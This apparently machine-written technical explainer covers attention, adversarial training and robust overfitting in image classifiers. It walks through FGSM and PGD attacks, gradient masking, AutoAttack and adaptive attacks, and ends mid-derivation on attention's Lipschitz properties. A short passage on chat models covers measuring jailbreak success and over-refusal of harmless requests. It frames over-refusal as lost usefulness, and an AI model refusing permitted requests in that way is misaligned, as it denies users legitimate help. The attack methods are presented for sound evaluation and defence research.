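# Attention, adversarial robustness and overfitting in trained neural networks

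## What are attention, adversarial training and robust overfitting?

Attention is an operation in a neural network that sets, for each input, how strongly each part of that input affects the network's next computation. It is the core of the transformer, the design behind today's language models and many image classifiers. Engineers also add smaller attention components to convolutional networks, an older family of image models that slide small learned filters across a picture. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist inputs that someone has altered slightly to make it fail, by including such inputs in its training. This defence works, but networks trained this way usually resist attacks on their training examples far better than attacks on new ones. Past a certain point, further training makes them worse at resisting attacks on new examples, which is called robust overfitting. Attention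 could plausibly ease or worsen this problem.

### Self-attention

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens. In text, a token is a word or a piece of a word, and the network looks up a learned vector for each one, called its embedding. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first transformer for machine translation, which used embeddings of 512 numbers.

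In a self-attention layer, each token's vector passes through three learned linear maps, which produce a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the layer takes the dot product of *i*'s query with the key of every token in the sequence, *i* included. That gives one score per token. The layer divides the scores by √d_k, where d_k is the length of the query and key vectors, and a function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

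$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

These numbers are the attention weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for token *i* is the average of all the values, weighted by these numbers. With the queries, keys and values of the whole sequence stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the layer computes

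$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The division by √d_k controls how sharp the attention weights are. If the entries of a query and a key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance d_k, so vectors with more entries tend to give scores of larger magnitude. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradient almost vanishes, which would stall learning.

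A single weighted average blurs together information from different tokens. The original transformer therefore runs eight attention heads in parallel. Each head has its own learned linear maps, which produce queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each. The model joins the heads' outputs and mixes them with another linear map. Next, a small feed-forward network processes each token separately. Models that write text one token at a time add a mask, which sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity so that they get zero weight.

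The number of attention scores grows with the square of the sequence length, and an image has too many pixels to treat each as a token. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut the image into square patches instead. An image of H by W pixels with patches P pixels wide gives N = HW/P² tokens, so a 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches gives 196. The vision transformer flattens each patch into a list of numbers, maps the list linearly to an embedding, and adds a learned position embedding, since nothing else in the sequence records where a patch came from. It also adds a learned token at the front, whose final state feeds the classifier.

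Convolution has built-in assumptions that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A vision transformer has to learn most of this from data. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues pre-trained on ImageNet alone (1.3 million images), their model with 307 million parameters did worse than the one with 86 million, despite regularisation. The larger models showed their full benefit only with 303 million images. Even without an attacker, the larger model's capacity, meaning how rich a set of functions it can fit, was too great for the smaller dataset.

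### Attention modules in convolutional networks

A convolutional layer outputs a stack of channels, each of which maps where in the image one learned filter responds. An attention module rescales that stack according to the input. The squeeze-and-excitation block, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017), does so channel by channel. It averages each channel *u_c* over all positions to get a single number *z_c*, passes the list of averages through two small layers, and multiplies each channel by the result:

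$$s = \sigma(W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 z)), \qquad \tilde{x}_c = s_c\,u_c$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The sigmoid was chosen because its gates are independent, so the block can emphasise several channels at once, whereas one softmax weight can rise only if others fall. "Attention" thus refers to two rather different operations, and a finding about one may not apply to the other.

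Woo, Park and colleagues (2018), in *CBAM*, added a spatial step. Their convolutional block attention module first gates the channels, using the maximum of each channel as well as its average. It then takes the average and the maximum across channels at every position, runs a 7 by 7 convolution over these two maps, and uses the sigmoid of the result to gate positions:

$$M_c(F) = \sigma(\text{MLP}(\text{AvgPool}(F)) + \text{MLP}(\text{MaxPool}(F)))$$

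$$M_s(F') = \sigma(f^{7\times7}([\text{AvgPool}(F');\,\text{MaxPool}(F')]))$$

F is the incoming stack of channels, F′ is the same stack after channel gating, and MLP stands for the two small layers. In Woo and colleagues' ImageNet tests, a standard 50-layer network (ResNet-50) had an error of 24.56%. Squeeze-and-excitation reduced this to 23.14%, and the full module reduced it to 22.66%.

These gains come with extra parameters. Squeeze-and-excitation adds about 2.5 million to ResNet-50, roughly a tenth of the original count, though it adds only 0.26% to the computation. The two networks therefore differ in capacity as well as attention. *Region Aware Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks for Image Segmentation* (2026) describes a variant that replaces the two small layers with a one-dimensional convolution over neighbouring channels. For a block with 256 channels, the convolution needs 5 weights,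 while the usual setting of the original design needs 8,192. This variant keeps the input-dependent gating but adds almost no capacity, so it is better suited to isolating the effect of attention.

### Adversarial examples and the attacker's budget

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known case in which a change too small to see switched a classifier's label for an image from "panda" to "gibbon".

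Goodfellow and colleagues argue that adversarial examples work because many tiny changes add up. In a linear unit with *n* inputs and weights of average magnitude *m*, an attacker can shift the output by εmn by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative one. No input moves by more than ε, but the effect grows with *n*, which is about 150,000 for a 224 by 224 colour image. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, and training on it gives little protection. In their tests on handwritten digits, an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples, one trained with random changes of plus or minus ε misclassified 86.2%, and one trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9%.

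Any claim of robustness needs a threat model, the set of input changes that the attacker may make. For images, this is usually every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that keeps each pixel within its valid range, where ε is called the perturbation budget. The ℓ∞ norm limits the change to any single pixel, while the ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the same ε means different things under the two norms. A common choice for small colour images is 8/255 in ℓ∞, or eight brightness levels out of 255. The attacker's knowledge also matters. A white-box attacker has the network's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only query the network or attack a substitute and hope the attack also works on the original.

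### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defence as one optimisation problem, with weights θ, examples *x* with labels *y*, loss L and allowed perturbations S:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

In the inner maximum, the weights are fixed and the attacker looks for the allowed input change that raises the loss most. In the outer minimum, the trainer chooses weights that keep this worst-case loss low. In practice, for each batch, the trainer crafts adversarial examples against the current weights and then updates the weights on those examples.

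For a deep network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so everything depends on the approximation. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues, which takes one step of full size:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$$

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes a targeted version of the attack, which steps in the opposite direction along the gradient for a label the attacker chooses, to make that label more likely.

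Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps from a random starting point inside the ball. In the notation of Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training*, a survey of the field, one step is

$$x'_{t+1} = \text{Proj}_{B(x,\varepsilon)}\left(x'_t + \alpha\,\text{sign}(\nabla_{x'_t} L(x'_t, y; \theta))\right)$$

The attack computes the gradient of the loss at the current altered image, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by α in that direction. The projection then brings back any pixel that is more than ε from its original value or outside its valid range. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps, with α set to 2 brightness levels and ε to 8. Seven steps could move a pixel 14 levels, so the projection is needed to keep the change within 8.

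Their best network reached 87.3% clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered test images). Its robust accuracy (accuracy under a stated attack and budget) was 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD. The weights are the same in all three cases, so accuracy falls only because the attack is stronger. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several images and found many distinct peaks of the loss, nearly all of similar height. This is good evidence that PGD is strong enough to stand in for the true maximum, though it cannot rule out a rare and much higher peak.

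The same experiments linked robustness to network capacity. A robust classifier must correctly classify every point in a ball around each image, not just the image itself, which requires a more intricate decision boundary. Small networks trained against PGD predicted one class for every input, although ordinary training could make them accurate. Adversarial training therefore gives its users a reason to choose larger networks.

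### Three kinds of overfitting

In ordinary overfitting, a network fits the peculiarities of its training examples, and its error on new examples rises while its training error keeps falling. Deep networks overfit in this way less than one would expect. Many keep improving on test data after reaching zero training error, so practitioners commonly train for as long as they can.

In robust overfitting, robust test accuracy peaks and then falls while the robust training loss keeps dropping. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) described the effect with a CIFAR-10 run in which robust test accuracy fell from 56.8% at its best to 48.6% at the end. The attack used in training does not weaken, and the network does resist it on the training images, but that resistance carries over less and less to images it has not seen.

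Catastrophic overfitting is a different failure from robust overfitting. The term comes from *Fast is better than free* (2020), which studied training with single-step attacks. These are attractive because FGSM needs only one gradient computation, while PGD needs one for every step. During such training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to 0% on the training data. The network has learned to defeat one particular attack, which estimates the loss across the whole ball from a single gradient, rather than memorised robust answers, so stronger attacks still succeed. In one comparison in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), FGSM training without early stopping ended at 0.00% adversarial accuracy, compared with about 50.5% for training with ten-step PGD.

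Starting FGSM from a random point helps for a while. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* attributes the benefit to shorter perturbations, because a straight-line approximation of the loss is more accurate over shorter distances, and reports that the random start stops working at larger perturbation budgets. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that on CIFAR-10 the random start only delays the collapse from about epoch 20 to about epoch 70, where an epoch is one pass through the training data.

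A PGD attack on a few training images is enough to distinguish catastrophic overfitting from robust overfitting, which appears only on held-out data. Early stopping limits the damage from both. Either can occur in single-step training, so calling a model trained this way "overfitted" does not identify which failure occurred.

### What changes for text

All of this assumes that an input can change by a small amount. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but words are discrete, so "good" can't be changed slightly in the same way. Attacks on text therefore take two main forms.

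An attacker can edit the text by swapping words for synonyms or inserting characters. The threat model is then a list of permitted edits instead of a ball, and finding the worst edit means searching over combinations. The attacker can use the gradient to find promising swaps but cannot simply follow it. Alternatively, the perturbation can be added to the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. Embeddings are continuous, so the ball, the budget and PGD apply again. Zhao and colleagues cite work that perturbs the embeddings of BERT, an early pre-trained language model.

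A perturbed embedding generally matches no real word, so resistance to such perturbations is only indirect evidence of resistance to text that a person could type. A language model that learns its embeddings during adversarial training could also, in principle, make them so large that a fixed-size perturbation becomes comparatively small, unless something holds their size fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues found a similar effect when they perturbed hidden layers instead of inputs, as the activations became very large in networks where they were unbounded.

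### Sensitivity, learning and capacity

Adding attention to a network and then training it adversarially can change several things at once. Attention may change how sensitive the network is to its input, because a small change to the input now affects the attention weights or gates as well as the features they multiply. It may also change which features the network learns, how much data it needs to learn them, and how well the attack used in training works against it. It usually changes the network's capacity too, because attention components add parameters and vision transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images.

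Raw comparisons mix these effects, and their results can point in opposite directions. *Impact of Attention on Adversarial Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Agrawal, Sonbhadra and colleagues, 2021) compared ResNet-50 with and without the attention module of Woo and colleagues, using no adversarial training. Under the same FGSM attack, the attention model did worse on CIFAR-10 (0.37% accuracy against 13.57%) but better on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes (19.29% against 13.4%). The training recipe can also have a large effect. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) raised a vision transformer's robust accuracy on ImageNet by 13.1 points, measured with AutoAttack, a standard ensemble of four attacks. It did this without changing the architecture, by using a different adversarial training recipe, chiefly with lighter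 data augmentation. So when an attention model is more robust than its rival, or overfits sooner, some or all of the difference may come from the model's size, its training recipe, its data or the strength of the attack rather than from attention itself.

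## How are robustness gains and generalisation losses measured?

The ranking of two networks can change depending on which measure a researcher reports, at what point in training, and against which attack. Attention often makes only a small difference, which is easy to misread.

### The measures and what each one hides

Clean accuracy is the easiest measure to obtain, but monitoring it alone can miss robust overfitting. In the CIFAR-10 run where robust test accuracy fell by 8.2 points, Rice and colleagues found that clean test accuracy rose from 86.1% to 86.6% over the same epochs.

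The drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training is the clean accuracy of an ordinarily trained network minus that of an adversarially trained network with the same architecture. Training against a weak attack also causes little drop, so the figure is meaningful only alongside a robust accuracy that has held up under a strong attack.

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack can fail to find a harmful change within the budget.

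The robust generalisation gap is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set. It measures how much of the robustness learned in training fails to carry over to new images, but not how robust the network is. For example, the small networks in Mądry and colleagues' experiments that predicted one class for every input would have a gap near zero.

The best-to-last drop is the highest robust test accuracy reached during training minus the robust test accuracy at the end. It measures how much training too long hurts robustness, and it varies a lot with the dataset and the type of attack. Under ℓ∞ attacks, Rice and colleagues found drops of 6.6 percentage points on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), 8.2 on CIFAR-10, 6.7 on CIFAR-100 and 22.8 on ImageNet. Under ℓ2 attacks, the drop on CIFAR-10 was 2.7 points.

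The drop also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. Rice and colleagues used single-step training for 50 epochs, with a learning rate that rose and then fell back to zero. The final network was about as robust as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run, but it avoided the drop only because training ended early enough. Noise can also look like overfitting. When they added 500,000 extra images with machine-generated labels, the drop was 6.9 points, which they attribute mainly to fluctuations in robust accuracy between epochs.

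Accuracy under an unseen threat model shows whether robustness extends beyond the kind of attack used in training. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) assembled a set of ImageNet attacks, four of them new, and found that the defences of the time gave little protection against them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists poor transfer across threat models among the limitations of adversarial training. An average over several unseen attacks can hide complete failure against one of them, so the accuracy under each attack matters too.

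### How the choice of checkpoint changes the verdict

The following figures are invented. Network A has no attention, network B has it, and both train against the same attack.

| | A | B (attention) | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust training accuracy, end of training | 90% | 95% | +5 |
| Robust test accuracy, best checkpoint | 52% | 55% | +3 |
| Robust test accuracy, last checkpoint | 45% | 46% | +1 |
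| Best-to-last drop | 7 points | 9 points | +2 |
| Robust generalisation gap, end of training | 45 points | 49 points | +4 |

B is more robust than A at both checkpoints, but it also overfits more by both measures. Attention raised peak robustness by 3 points, but B then lost 2 more points than A as training continued, leaving it only 1 point ahead at the end. A researcher who stops early would therefore report a clear gain, while one who trains to the end would report a gain that might be noise. Comparing one model's best checkpoint with the other's last is much more misleading. Attention appears to give a 10-point advantage when B's best is compared with A's last, but a 6-point deficit when B's last is compared with A's best.

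TRADES, a 2019 training method that balances clean error against robust error, similarly owed most of its apparent advance over plain PGD training to when training stopped. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%, but Rice and colleagues found that this figure relied on an early checkpoint and that accuracy fell to 49.4% when they trained TRADES to the end. Plain PGD training with the same architecture and test attack, also taken at its best checkpoint, reached 57.7%.

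Both of those best checkpoints were chosen on the test set, which biases their measured accuracy upward. Every measured accuracy contains some noise, and the highest of many measurements is likely to be one that noise has raised. Suppose a network's true robust accuracy stays at 50% over 20 checkpoints, and the measurements scatter independently around it with a standard deviation of half a point. The best of the 20 will then be about 0.9 points too high on average. The bias does not cancel out when researchers compare two networks, because the one with the noisier curve gains more from the selection.

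The remedy is to choose the checkpoint using validation data, which is kept out of both training and testing. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images for this. Their chosen checkpoint had a robust test accuracy of 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set. This 0.2-point bias hardly matters beside a drop of 8 points, but it could matter when an attention module appears to add half a point, and it may well be larger in a noisier run.

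### Why weak attacks mislead

Measured robust accuracy is too high when the attack used to test the network is weak. Often the cause is gradient masking, in which a network looks robust because its gradients are too uninformative to guide the attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that a gradient-based attack can fail in this way even if there are no fewer harmful inputs.

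Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, show how little it takes. A classifier computes a score for each class, called a logit, and a final softmax turns the logits *z* into probabilities *p*. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −log *p_y*, where *y* is the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the image is

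$$\nabla_x \text{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the network is very confident, *p_y* is close to 1 and every other *p_i* is close to 0, so all the coefficients are close to zero. Because a computer stores numbers with limited precision, it may round the coefficients to exactly zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 has this effect without changing any decision. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 network whose logits were already large enough to cause the problem. A 100-step attack on the cross-entropy lowered its accuracy only from 81.3% to 79.7%, which made the network look almost immune, but their full set of attacks lowered it to 40.2%.

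That set is AutoAttack, and it needs no tuning by the user. Two of its four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of twice the budget ε and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and resumes from the best point so far. One version maximises the cross-entropy. The other aims at nine wrong classes in turn, using a variant of the difference of logits ratio:

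$$\text{DLR} = \frac{\max_{k \neq y} z_k - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here *z*_(1) and *z*_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying every logit by the same number changes the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so large logits can't make the gradient vanish.

The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the decision. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. It tries up to 5,000 random changes per image and keeps those that help the attack. An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already recommended taking the most successful attack for each image, since different attacks may succeed on different images.

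Three of the CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested show why the variety matters. Apart from the last column, the figures are robust accuracies from their tests, in per cent.

| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
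| k-winners-take-all | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |
| A 2020 defence with 93.5% clean accuracy | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |

On the adversarially trained network, the three gradient-based attacks give nearly the same results, and random search does worse, as expected, because it has less information. K-winners-take-all keeps only the largest outputs of each layer, so tiny input changes make the network's output change abruptly. FAB had no success against it, and random search beat every gradient-based attack, which is a sign of gradient masking. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, checks for this sign automatically and flags a result as possibly unreliable if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient-based attacks.

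Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from recent papers, excluding those with random components. All but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported, 13 of them by more than 10 percentage points. Even the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues fell from 58% to 53.4%. At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, all six CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracy above 90% had robust accuracy below 37%, though the original papers had claimed 57% or more for four of them. Their weak robustness explains why they had lost so little clean accuracy.

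AutoAttack remains the usual test, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the default perturbation budget of 8/255 is unrealistically strong and alters images so much that simple detectors can catch nearly all of them. This is a fair objection to using robust accuracy to predict how often attacks succeed in practice, but it matters less when comparing two networks, since both face the same attack. Detectors are not a dependable defence either. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* recalls earlier work in which attackers who knew the detector evaded all ten methods tested.

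### What adaptive attacks add

AutoAttack is the same for every network, whereas an adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. The attacker knows exactly how the defence works and is limited only by the threat model. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) used adaptive attacks on thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. Nearly all the papers proposing these defences had already tried adaptive attacks, often reusing one that had broken an earlier defence. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. An attention-based defence that reweights channels has also failed against an adaptive attack.

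They also found that adding a defence to adversarial training often gave less robustness than adversarial training alone. If the added defence makes the training attack fail, the network trains on weak adversarial examples and never learns to resist strong ones. An attention component could also make the training attack fail, which is a reason to check the attack during training as well as at the end.

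A later case shows how much AutoAttack can miss. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) examined a classifier that adds noise to an image at several resolutions and combines predictions from several layers. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, its accuracy was 61.8% under AutoAttack and 54.0% under PGD with 500 steps. The rule for combining layers masked gradients, so the researchers crafted adversarial images on a copy that averaged the layers' predictions instead. Those images reduced the original network's accuracy to 32.6%. Averaging gradients over the network's random noise reduced it to 27.5%, and further refinements, with the strongest result taken from two attacks, reduced it to 10.9%.

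Attacks need checking too, because an earlier version of the same evaluation had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times larger than the budget. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished adversarial images and use a separate program to test them against the original network. They also test an attack's strength by retraining the network's last layer so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby. An attack that misses some of these examples is too weak to measure robustness. The original evaluation of the defence passed this test only 60% of the time.

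### Softmax underflow in attention blocks

Transformers have a source of gradient masking that convolutional networks mostly lack. A convolutional classifier usually has one softmax, at its output, but a vision transformer also has one in every attention block. The rounding problem that Croce and Hein found at the output can therefore occur throughout a vision transformer.

To compute attention weights, software normally subtracts the largest score from all the others before taking exponentials. If the second-largest score is lower by Δ, its exponential is *e*^(−Δ), which in 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero once Δ exceeds roughly 100. Programmers call this underflow. One token then gets a weight of exactly 1 and all the rest get 0. The effect on the gradient follows from the derivative of a softmax weight *a_i* with respect to a score *s_j*:

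$$\frac{\partial a_i}{\partial s_j} = a_i\,(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - a_j)$$

The bracketed 1 equals one when *i* and *j* are the same token and zero otherwise. When the attention weights are all 1 or 0, the derivative is zero for every pair, and the gradient contains no information about how changing the image might shift attention to another token. The masking is partial because the gradient can still reach the image through the values that attention averages.

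Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, plotted Δ for an ordinarily trained vision transformer and found gaps in the hundreds in the later blocks. To correct this, they multiply the scores in each block by a factor before the softmax. A factor below 1 shrinks the gaps and restores the gradient. Their attack uses gradient steps to find the per-block factors that most change the network's internal features, then generates adversarial images on the rescaled network.

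An adversarially trained transformer for CIFAR-10 had 61.1% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD. Rescaling the scores lowered this to 58.0%, a correction of 3.1 points. For GAMA, a stronger attack, the correction was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100. Running plain PGD for 1,000 steps did not close the gap. Multiplying the scores by 10 raised apparent robust accuracy to 66.8% but lowered clean accuracy. In a wider comparison of adversarial training methods in their original form, the correction to 100-step PGD ranged from 3.5 to 5.5 points.

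The correction can reverse a ranking. Jain and Dutta also trained a transformer with occasional rescaling to keep its attention scores moderate. It looked 1 point less robust than the ordinary adversarially trained version under plain PGD (58.1% against 59.1%), but was 3.5 points more robust under AutoAttack (56.6% against 53.1%). Another check also suggests that PGD overstated the ordinary version's robustness. A large enough budget should bring any classifier's accuracy to zero, but under 20-step PGD the ordinary version's accuracy was still above zero at a budget of 100/255. The same attack reduced the rescaled version's accuracy to zero at about 60/255.

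The size of the correction is somewhat uncertain because rescaling slightly changes the network under attack. Clean accuracy only fell from 87.4% to 87.3%, so the change was small, but some of the lost robustness could be specific to the rescaled network. Running the saved adversarial images through the original network, as Zhang and colleagues do, would resolve this uncertainty.

AutoAttack still gave the lowest figure for every network in Jain and Dutta's comparison, by 0.4 to 1.5 points. A study that uses AutoAttack therefore avoids most of the error they found, but it may not avoid all of it. Three of AutoAttack's four attacks rely on gradients that pass through the same attention blocks, and Jain and Dutta did not combine AutoAttack with rescaling. A comparison that relies on plain PGD is much more exposed to this error and could overstate the robustness gain from attention by several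 points.

### Measures for language models

For a text classifier, the counterpart of robust accuracy is accuracy after attack, the share of test texts that the model still labels correctly after the attacker makes the permitted edits. An edit that changes a text's meaning may also change its correct label, so some predictions counted as errors may be correct.

Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attacker gets the intended outcome. For classifiers, researchers often count only the texts that the model labelled correctly before the attack. A model can then have a lower, and so better, attack success rate than another model while being less accurate both with and without an attack. In another invented example, one model's accuracy falls from 90% to 54% under attack, so 40% of the attacks succeed. A second model's accuracy falls from 80% to 52%, so 35% succeed.

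With a chat model, the attacker usually wants a harmful answer that the model has been trained to refuse. The measured success rate depends on the judge, often another language model, and on how many attempts the attacker gets. If one model gives the harmful answer on the first attempt and another on the tenth, both have an attack success rate of 100% after ten attempts. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) therefore also measures the attacker's compute, by counting the arithmetic operations needed before half the attacks succeed.

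A chat model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero but would be useless. The share of harmless requests that a model refuses measures this loss of usefulness, as the drop in clean accuracy does for image classifiers. These refusals are also failures to generalise, since the model has learned to refuse based on surface features that harmful and harmless requests share. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer process is harmless but shares a verb with many harmful requests. A test set of ordinary questions would not reveal this problem, so the test set needs to include harmless requests that look suspicious.

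### Controls for a fair test of attention

A fair test needs two networks with about the same number of parameters. If an attention module adds a tenth to one network's parameters, the other should get a similar increase, for example through wider layers. Matching parameter counts doesn't match capacity exactly, particularly between a transformer and a convolutional network, but it removes the most obvious alternative explanation, that the results differ because one network has more parameters.

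A fair comparison also depends on the training recipe. Zhao and colleagues list activation functions, normalisation layers, dropout (randomly switching off units during training) and network depth among the components that strongly affect adversarial training. In Rice and colleagues' tuning runs, changing only the learning rate moved the best robust accuracy of one small network between 49.0% and 54.0%, a range wider than the 3 points attributed to attention in the invented example. Using identical settings can still be unfair to transformers if the settings were tuned for convolutional networks. Debenedetti and colleagues gained 13.1 points with a new recipe, which shows how much a transformer can lose this way. It is better to give each architecture the same amount of tuning over the same range of settings, on validation data, and to report both the chosen checkpoint and the last one.

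Networks being compared should learn from the same data, including any used for pre-training. Jain and Dutta's transformers started from weights trained on ImageNet, and for the CIFAR experiments they also learned from artificially generated images. Comparing them with a convolutional network trained only on CIFAR-10 would measure the effect of the data as much as that of the architecture. The norm and perturbation budget must also be the same for both networks, in training and in testing. The tests should include AutoAttack and an adaptive attack on the attention component, such as one that rescales its scores.

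Finally, the experiment needs several random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Rice and colleagues' "±" values describe variation over the last five epochs of a run, not between runs. There is also sampling error. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is half a point with 10,000 test images and 5 points with 100. Zhang and colleagues could use 100 images because their attack lowered accuracy by about 50 points, but confirming network B's 1-point lead at the last checkpoint would require the full test set and repeated training runs.

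## Why can attention amplify a small change to the input?

A small change to the input changes both the weights in a self-attention layer and the values it averages, whereas a convolutional layer applies the same filters to every input. Before any adversarial training, how much the change in weights matters depends on the attention scores and the values being averaged.

### The two-token case

Suppose a token attends to only two tokens, whose scores differ by *g*. Softmax then reduces to the logistic function. The weight *w* on the higher-scoring token, and the rate at which it changes with the gap, are

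$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-g}}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dg} = w(1-w)$$

With two tokens, the attention weights are most sensitive to the gap between the scores when the scores tie. The slope there is 0.25, and it falls towards zero as the gap grows. An attacker who widens the gap by 0.4 raises the weight on the higher-scoring token from 0.50 to 0.60 if the scores were tied, but only from 0.982 to 0.988 if the gap was already 4.

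A wide gap between scores gives only partial protection. A change large enough to close a gap of 4 still moves the attention weight from 0.98 to 0.50, although gradient masking may prevent an attack from finding such a change.

The effect on the output also depends on the values. If these are *v*₁ and *v*₂, the output is *wv*₁ + (1 − *w*)*v*₂, and a small shift δ*g* in the gap changes it by about

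$$w(1-w)\,(v_1 - v_2)\,\delta g$$

The shift of 0.4 from a tie moves the output by about 0.1 when the values are 1 and 0, and by about 2 when they are 10 and −10. If the two values are equal, the shift in weights doesn't change the output.

Any amplification in attention must come from the steps before and after softmax, which turn tokens into scores and multiply the weights by values, because softmax's own output changes by at most half as much as its input. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) prove in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* that the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change, is exactly 1/2 for softmax and 1/4 for the sigmoid, correcting earlier published values of 1 for both.

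### Token norms, the query-key matrix and the values

For any number of tokens, write the score as *s_ij* = *x_i*ᵀ*Mx_j*, where the matrix *M* combines the query map, the key map and the division by √d_k. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, derive how the output responds when every token changes slightly. In terms of the attention weights *a_ij*, the values *v_j* and the output *o_i*, their formula becomes

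$$\delta o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,\delta v_j \;+\; \sum_j a_{ij}\,(v_j - o_i)\,\delta s_{ij}$$

$$\delta s_{ij} = \delta x_i^T M x_j + x_i^T M\,\delta x_j$$

The first sum is the change that would occur if the attention weights stayed fixed. It is an average of the changes in the values, so for a single token it can't exceed the largest of them. The second sum comes from the shift in attention weights and has no such limit. Doubling the query-key matrix *M* doubles every change in score. Doubling the length of every token doubles both the changes in score and the differences between values, so for the same attention weights the second sum becomes four times as large.

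However, larger tokens or a larger *M* also change the attention weights by widening the gaps between scores, which pushes softmax towards its flat region. Whether the layer becomes more sensitive overall depends on how close the leading scores are.

### Why dot-product attention has no global limit

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant when tokens can be arbitrarily large. Their proof keeps one token exactly at the point where its scores tie. Let each of *N* tokens be a single number, and let token *i* be zero. Its score with every token is then zero, so it spreads its attention evenly and its output is the mean of all the tokens. If it moves slightly away from zero, its output changes at the rate

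$$\frac{\partial o_i}{\partial x_i} = a\,\text{Var}(x_1,\dots,x_N) + \frac{1}{N}$$

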